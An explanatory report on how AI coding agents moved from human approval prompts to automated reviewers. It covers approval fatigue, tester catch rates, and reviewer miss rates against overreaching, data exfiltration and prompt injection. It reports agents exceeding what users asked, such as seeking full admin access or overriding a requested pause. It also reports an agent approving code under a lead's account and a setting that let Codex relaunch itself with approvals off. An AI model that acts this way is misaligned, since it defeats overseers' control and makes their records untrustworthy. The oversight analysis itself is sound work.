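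### Bringing back human sign-off

Amazon is the best-documented example of a company that added human review after outages journalists linked to AI, though it disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, an AWS tool for tracking cloud costs failed in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, but Amazon said an employee had misconfigured access controls and that the same mistake could happen with any tool. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

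In the second case, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone later deleted the reference. A senior vice president reportedly planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

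Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, including a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026). Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a reason to play down their part in an outage, but the evidence against its account comes from leaked documents. Only the peer review rule for production access is confirmed.

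DORA warns that companies often respond to outages by adding approvals, which slow releases and make each one larger. Adding friction only for the most critical systems would fit DORA's guidance better than a rule covering all AI-assisted work. But the extra friction might not have prevented the wiki incident. A person was already involved, and a second engineer would have needed to check the advice against something more current than the wiki.

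A rule requiring a person's approval can also fail without anyone openly breaking it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up that was preparing for an audit of its controls. The company merged 786 pull requests, 657 of them associated with AI agents. Partway through, it began requiring approval from someone other than the author. All of the next 263 merges that the rule covered passed this check. But in 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead.

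The lead may have made some of these decisions and told the agent to record them, but no one can tell from the records who decided. DORA advises replacing the board with peer reviews that the development platform records, and this problem undermines part of that advice. *Who Approved This?* recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account submitted it, and ensuring that agents' credentials don't give access to the controls that govern the agents.

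Another Bashi engineer also used reviewing agents but checked their findings before deciding. Both engineers said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines. For example, to catch the shop's double charge, a reviewer would have to find out what the bank does when it receives the same payment twice.

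## Why people catch fewer errors as automation improves

A person who supervises a good automatic system has to catch rare failures in work they no longer do themselves. Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it badly. They then leave people the parts they could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But the computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

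As automation improves, people catch fewer errors for four reasons. Errors become rare, so people stop expecting them. Prompts repeat until answering them is a habit. People lose track of what the system is doing, and skills they no longer use fade. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a refresher course will not do much for a programmer who approves prompts out of habit.

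### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, people missed 30 percent of the targets instead of 7 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect seems to worsen at still lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

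Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1 percent of all cases. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in other ways too, but one would expect radiologists to try harder when the patients seemed real.

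People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they become less willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but it made them require much stronger evidence before saying "yes". The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they were right. Most overseers get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

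When dangerous commands are rare, it is often reasonable to demand more evidence before refusing one. Suppose that 90 percent of an agent's dangerous commands contain something odd, such as an unfamiliar web address, and so do 1 percent of its harmless ones. If a third of all commands are dangerous, an odd command is dangerous 98 percent of the time, but if only one in 5,000 is, that falls to less than 2 percent. A programmer who refused every odd command would then mostly be blocking useful work, and so learns to approve them, including the few that are dangerous.

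A recent experiment suggests that boredom is a large part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. The result relies on people's own reports. It does not necessarily conflict with the findings on willingness, because a daydreaming person may answer "nothing there" by default.

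### Habit

Habit depends on how many times a person has answered the same kind of question, even if the rate of danger never changes. Bainbridge noted that plants sometimes made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the same problem "approval fatigue". In March 2026 the company reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. The rise might mean only that the agent had improved. To distinguish good judgement from habit, someone has to plant commands that a careful person would refuse.

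### Losing track of the situation

Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge used this to show what an operator lacks when an automatic system suddenly hands over control. An approval prompt puts a programmer in a similar position. A coding agent may have worked for half an hour while the programmer answered email, and now it needs approval to delete a directory. Whether the deletion is safe depends on what the agent put in the directory and whether anything else uses it.

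In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems. They concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Much of an agent's value is that programmers can do something else while it runs, so those who use it this way create these conditions on purpose.

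Passi and Singh studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that agents that are right most of the time can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. They add that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge pointed out that experienced operators may become inexperienced after years of monitoring. When they take over, something has probably already gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual. She also worried that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Programmers who learn by supervising agents could face the same difficulty.

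Studies of pilots suggest that manual skills last better than mental ones when automation does most of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Approving an agent's commands depends almost entirely on mental skills like these.

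Doctors may be affected too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become used to a system that pointed things out to them.

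### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because they had changed only the text. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals.

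The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89 percent of the time. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other let through, so readers can calculate how often both caught the command and how often both missed it.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
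|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated reviewer refused 937 commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, but they caught 6. The commands that the software missed were apparently hard for people to catch as well. Hopkins warned that real barriers often depend on one another, and this is a small example.

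The testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop looks like habit, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the command at random. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the later group. People also learn from fifty harmless prompts in a row that danger is rare, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of habit from the effect of that expectation.

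There are other reasons to be careful with the result:

- The testers had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own files are at risk may read more closely.
- Anthropic was testing its own product and used the findings to justify a change in the default.
- It does not report how many harmless commands each side refused. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent.
- Even on these terms, as Willison noted, the automated reviewer would have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

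Some of the study's artificial features could have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and with one dangerous prompt per session, they probably saw such prompts far more often than most programmers do. Their catch rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the automated reviewer's. The 13.6 percent rate may not apply to ordinary programmers, but real conditions are unlikely to reverse the result.

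People can do better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The players knew it was a test, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats. The average player still missed a third of the threats, though players missed only 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands. Just over 35 percent of players caught every threat, but many of them also blocked a lot of safe commands. Only 20.8 percent caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five. The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the rarity of threats may explain only part of the gap between the two results.

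Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

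### What a low catch rate means over a year

Suppose a programmer answers 200 prompts every day, and one in 5,000 is dangerous. A dangerous prompt then appears every 25 days on average, or 14.6 times a year. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Average time between catches | Dangerous actions allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 147 days | 12.1 |
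| Average tester | 13.6% | 184 days | 12.6 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 500 days | 13.9 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 28 days | 1.6 |

At the average tester's rate, the programmer catches one dangerous command in almost 37,000 prompts and approves about six others. If the programmer refuses 3 percent of prompts, as Claude Code users do, about one in 1,100 refusals stops a dangerous command. The rest may still be useful, for instance by steering the agent away from a clumsy solution. But they could give the programmer, and anyone counting refusals, a false impression of how well the check works.

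The danger rate in this example is invented, and the benefit of a catch depends on what it prevents. One refusal every six months might be worth the trouble if it saves a customer database, but not if the command could have been undone in a minute.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code users refuse only 3 percent of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Users who approve almost every command will evidently object when the agent asks a different kind of question. They see a plan before the work starts, when changes are easy to make. The plan also concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does.

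But the two figures measure different things. Most people who reject a plan probably want a different result or a simpler method, and few have spotted a danger, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of a high catch rate. A sound plan can also lead to a bad action. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer blocked this, but a plan that said "set up billing access" would have looked fine.

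*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Shifting human attention from commands to plans would make that mistake more harmful unless something else checked the commands.

Judging by the figures, people could decide what the agent should do and how far it may go, and leave routine commands to an automated reviewer and fixed limits. They would then have enough attention for the few actions that are both serious and hard to reverse. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the programmer in the example saw two prompts a day instead of 200, each could include an explanation of what would be lost if the action went wrong. But if those prompts were poorly chosen, the programmer would see fewer of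 the harmful actions.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces more text than they can read, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they become less able to judge the next decision.

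The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approvals, and a tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which make the next user less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents an argument rather than an experiment and does not show that the loop has occurred in any particular product.

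Their remedies fall into six groups. The last column of the table matches each group to the causes described above.

| Remedy | Examples | Main cause addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question before a risky step | Habit |
| Decision design | Fewer approvals, related changes grouped for review, automatic checks first | Habit and losing track |
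| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, or alerts when review times fall but approvals do not | Rare errors and habit |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in judging its output | Fading skills |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Habit and mind wandering |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who do not gain from approving, and rewards for careful review | Weak motivation |

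Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, have the most relevant experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10 percent of displays. When the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports in many countries already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

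The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A company that plants disk-wiping commands might make its programmers better at spotting those commands, which they already notice fairly often, but no better at spotting a subtle data leak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried several remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Companies could reduce that risk by telling users straight away when an error was planted.

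Slowing people down does not reliably help them catch errors. People still tended to miss rare targets when they were forced to wait before answering, and when they were shown which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Both remedies add time without changing what people expect to find. Asking users to state what a command will delete might work better, since they cannot answer out of habit, but they may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb their overreliance.

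Some evidence supports changing incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people's own motivation helped, which is another reason to suspect that Anthropic's testers did worse than programmers protecting their own code. The evidence for breaks is the drop from 17 to 5 percent in that experiment, along with older studies that Bainbridge cited, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

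Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that users seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong one. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

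Anthropic's experiment raises a harder objection. A company could accept everything Mitchell and colleagues say about human attention and conclude that it should stop relying on people to check individual commands. Even if their remedies tripled the testers' catch rate, it would reach only about 41 percent, less than half the automated reviewer's. People would still have to set the automated reviewer's limits, notice when it starts to miss things, and take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues' case is stronger for these jobs, which involve rare errors, long quiet periods and skills that few people will practise. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which seldom require human intervention, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

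## How coding agents came to run without asking by default

Early coding agents asked a person to approve most commands before running them. By late 2026, new users of Cursor, an AI code editor, and of Anthropic's Claude Code on its individual and team plans got an automated reviewer by default instead. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offered a similar reviewer but still asked the user by default.

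The makers of coding agents made running without asking the default over a series of releases. Some releases added an option that users could ignore, and some expanded what an agent could do without asking permission. Others changed who reviews an action or what the default setting is.

| Date | Product | What the maker did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | VS Code | Added an experimental setting that approves every tool the agent uses | New option |
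| Mid-2025 | VS Code | Let users auto-approve selected terminal commands | New option |
| September 2025 | VS Code | Switched the April setting off for everyone and added a warning | Tightening |
| March 2026 | VS Code | Added a menu of permission levels, including Autopilot, which also answers the agent's questions | New option, wider permission |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Added auto mode | New option, change of reviewer |
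| April 2026 | Codex | Added Auto-review | New option, change of reviewer |
| June 2026 | VS Code | Offered Autopilot to users without their having to enable it in settings | Change of default, for availability only |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Started new sessions in auto mode on individual and team plans | Change of default |
| 22 October 2026 | Claude apps | Announced the same default for most Claude apps from the following week | Change of default |
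| 26 October 2026 | VS Code | Made "Assisted permissions" generally available | New option, change of reviewer |
| Undated | Cursor | Launched Auto-review as the default for new users | Change of reviewer, change of default |

### What "enabled by default" meant in VS Code

VS Code's sequence is the longest, and it includes a step back. Version 1.99, which GitHub (2025) announced in April 2025, added the setting that approves every tool. In June a user complained on social media that clicking "Continue" was like a full-time job. Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, recommended the setting in reply, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025).

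Three months later Microsoft made the setting harder to turn on. Microsoft wrote in *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), its notes for a September release, that users were turning it on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve individual terminal commands. Microsoft renamed the setting without carrying over anyone's choice, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again and get past a warning. The same release made the agent ask before editing system folders and certain configuration files.

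The next changes instead made it easier to skip approval. VS Code's February 2026 release let users turn on global auto-approval by typing "/yolo" in the chat (GitHub, 2026). In March, it added a menu with three approval levels: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot (GitHub, 2026). Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent had to research and write a short article and check its word count. On the default level, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another.

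The tester then told the agent to stop and ask if it found more than one suitable code repository. With approvals bypassed, it found several and waited for an answer. On Autopilot, it asked, got no quick reply and chose a repository itself. Autopilot therefore removed the pause the tester had asked for, as well as security prompts.

In June, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) announced that "Autopilot is now enabled by default". The release seems to have made Autopilot available to everyone without making it the starting mode. In March, users had to turn on a preview setting before they could choose Autopilot. The June notes mention a separate setting for the level at which new chats begin, and Microsoft's current guide, *Manage approvals and permissions*, gives that level as "Manual permissions". Microsoft does not explicitly say that the starting mode stayed the same, but GitHub's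 (2026) summary of that summer's releases mentions no new starting level either. Techzine reported the announcement as a change for all users, which a reader could easily take to mean that agents would now start unsupervised.

Even so, the warning on first use was now the only remaining obstacle for a user who wanted Autopilot. The current guide also describes a less obvious way to turn off the approval prompts. In the editor's window for managing agents, a user can give an agent its own "worktree", a separate working copy of the project. The agent then always runs without asking for approval. The separate copy protects the user's files from unwanted edits, but it does not by itself limit which commands the agent runs or which outside services it contacts.

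### How auto mode became Claude Code's default

At first, Claude Code asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach but takes work to maintain. They could also start the program with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag, which removed every prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic added its automated reviewer, auto mode, as a third option.

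At first Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who were already skipping permission prompts. It said switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully, and warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Five months later, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and nothing changed for those with a pinned default. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. The company also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation, which removed a small financial reason to keep the approval prompts.

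Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it kept its most practical warning, that people should review high-stakes production changes themselves. But the August announcement dropped the remark about a regression and the advice on who should use the mode. New users get a notice in the product, but many will never read the announcement, whereas a person who opts into a mode has at least some reason to find out what it does.

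Anthropic had also changed its basis for comparison. In March it compared auto mode both with no prompts and with careful approval. In August it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That may well be the right test of what most people will gain or lose, but its baseline shifts as users' behaviour changes. It takes their behaviour in 2026 as given, however it came about.

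According to Anthropic's documentation, a command-line user can switch from auto mode back to the mode that asks for permission by pressing Shift+Tab once. Anthropic now labels that mode "Manual" but says its name in the settings file is still "default", even though many new sessions no longer start in it.

### How an action reaches a model or a person

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each action in roughly this order:

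1. **Standing permission.** Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do commands covered by a narrow allow rule. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
2. **Automated review.** Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. A quick first stage leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower second stage reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.
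3. **Another attempt.** When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user.
4. **A person.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these actions done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

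The other products use the same basic sequence but differ in what they do with a refusal.

| Product and mode | What runs without the reviewer | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Auto-review | Actions the sandbox or a stored rule already allows | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user, and repeated refusals interrupt its work |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Many commands covered by allow rules or a sandbox | The agent gets an explanation and can often continue differently |
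| Copilot, Assisted permissions | Actions that need no permission | The user decides |

The last row shows an important difference in what happens when a request isn't approved automatically. GitHub (2026) describes a model that approves clearly safe requests and sends all others to the user. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor usually let the agent try again before asking the user. This reduces interruptions, but users may never learn that the agent attempted something dangerous unless they read the record.

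OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate in that the sandbox keeps the same limits and the same requests need approval. But changing the reviewer can matter more for human oversight than widening permissions, because nearly all of those requests no longer go to a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for a person. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times, so automated review cut the share of actions that interrupted a person from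 7.2 percent to 0.03 percent.

OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the ratios depend on the work and on how strict the sandbox is. The snapshot also shows that manual approval never covered most actions, because people had already left 93 percent of the agent's work to the sandbox. Neither a person nor the reviewer would have checked a harmful edit inside that boundary.

OpenAI gives its own staff less freedom than Codex allows. Codex includes a "Full Access" mode without a sandbox, but OpenAI (2026) requires its employees' agents to stay inside one, blocks some web addresses and requires approval before the agents contact unfamiliar ones. Staff cannot override these requirements. Auto-review is one of several protections there, so its results may not apply to a user who has none of the others.

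For customers, Codex's default has not changed. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. To use Auto-review, desktop users must first add it to the menu and then select it.

### What the automated reviewers miss

An automated reviewer can fail by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The published tests of how often reviewers allow harmful actions used different sets of actions, so the rates below cannot be used to rank the products.

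| Reviewer | Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent overreaching | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of hostile instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 0.7% |

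Anthropic called the 17 percent "the honest number" because it came from real sessions in which Claude had exceeded what its user wanted. It represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The test also included only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It therefore left out overreaching that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

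In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix this. A request to tidy up some work, for example, may or may not include permission to delete part of it, and sometimes only the user knows.

The rate also reflects a choice about how often to interrupt users. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent and raised the misses to 17 percent. The trade is reasonable, because blocking 8.5 percent of harmless actions would drive many people back to skipping permissions. However, Anthropic could change the balance in a later version without changing the mode's name or its place as the default, and users would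 notice only that it interrupted them more or less often.

The classifier did better in later tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked it with synthetic cases and suggested improvements. The share of all Apollo's cases that the classifier missed then fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught, which the overall figure doesn't show.

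Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in this test. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69 percent. The results are therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer works than that Anthropic's does. Attacks still succeeded more often against Codex, though OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

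OpenAI's 0.7 percent miss rate covers running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The reviewer missed 9.8 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They also say that Auto-review cannot guarantee security and should not be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

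OpenAI does not report how many of the 713 approvals in its snapshot were mistakes. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer caught 90 percent of harmful requests, as it did in the synthetic test of overreaching, there would have been about eight harmful requests, and the reviewer would have approved one. A person with the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers would have answered all 720 prompts and stopped about one of the eight. If the reviewer caught only 50 percent, there would have been 14 harmful requests and it would have approved seven, but the person would still have missed more of them.

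Cursor has published much less about errors. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. They contrast this with some corporate customers, where about 40 percent of actions had previously been blocked, but a share of chats is not comparable to a share of actions. Neither figure shows how many harmful actions get through. Cursor could publish a miss rate, because it built a test set that includes 6,122 examples from its own staff's sessions and synthetic dangerous cases.

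### How users had already loosened the settings

By the time Anthropic changed the default, many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Its figures for June 2026 show several ways this happened:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
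- 62 percent of users had either bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Some of those allow rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that permits any command beginning with "python", for example, lets the agent run any Python code it writes, including code that deletes files. Anthropic says that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, 48 percent of active users had rules that allowed almost anything. Otherwise, about 24 percent did.

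OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with approvals switched off. These employees worked for a company that builds such agents, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Auto mode partly reverses this. It ignores the broadest allow rules, so commands that previously ran unchecked now go to the classifier. It keeps the narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. But the broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to Manual to be more careful may therefore let the agent run any Python script without a check.

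### Whether the new default restored a check or completed its removal

Anthropic's figures support two accounts of the August change. In the first, users had already abandoned the check, and auto mode gave them a working one. A person who allows every Python command has no protection against a harmful Python script, so a classifier that stops even half of such scripts is a large improvement. The health company Garner Health replaced hand-written lists of allowed commands with auto mode for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because prompts were pushing engineers to bypass permissions entirely. The classifier has refused at least one action in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, though that figure does not show how many of the refusals were right.

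This account is strongest for people with broad allow rules and no chosen default, whom the change moved to auto mode automatically. It is weaker for the quarter of sessions that began with permissions bypassed. Users who had pinned that mode as their default kept it, and those who had set it without pinning it might be asked rather than moved automatically. The change also moved people who had never touched their settings, including any who read the prompts carefully. In March, Anthropic had told careful users that auto mode might be a step backwards. The new default therefore reached people who still had a human check more effectively than people who had chosen to have none.

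In the second account, the makers' choices created the habit that Anthropic later gave as a reason for removing the prompt. They decided which actions needed approval and put an option to silence future prompts next to the approve button. The best evidence for this account is VS Code's history, since its users misunderstood a setting that GitHub's chief executive had publicly recommended. The trial with nine and 13 prompts for one short article also suggests that much of the irritation came from prompts about trivial steps.

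A better design might have preserved more human review. OpenAI now advises users who face too many reviews to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve routine requests. Assisted permissions takes another approach, in which a model approves the safe requests and leaves the doubtful ones to the user. If Codex had sent the reviewer's refusals to a person, the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would have produced seven prompts instead of 720, few enough to read carefully. The user still would not have seen any harmful requests among the 713 that the reviewer approved.

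The makers can fairly reply that in 2025 they may not have had a reviewer that was fast, cheap and accurate enough, and that people asked them to remove the prompts. Anthropic's testers also caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, before the session could have tired them much. This is evidence against the second account, unless the testers had already picked up the habit from other tools.

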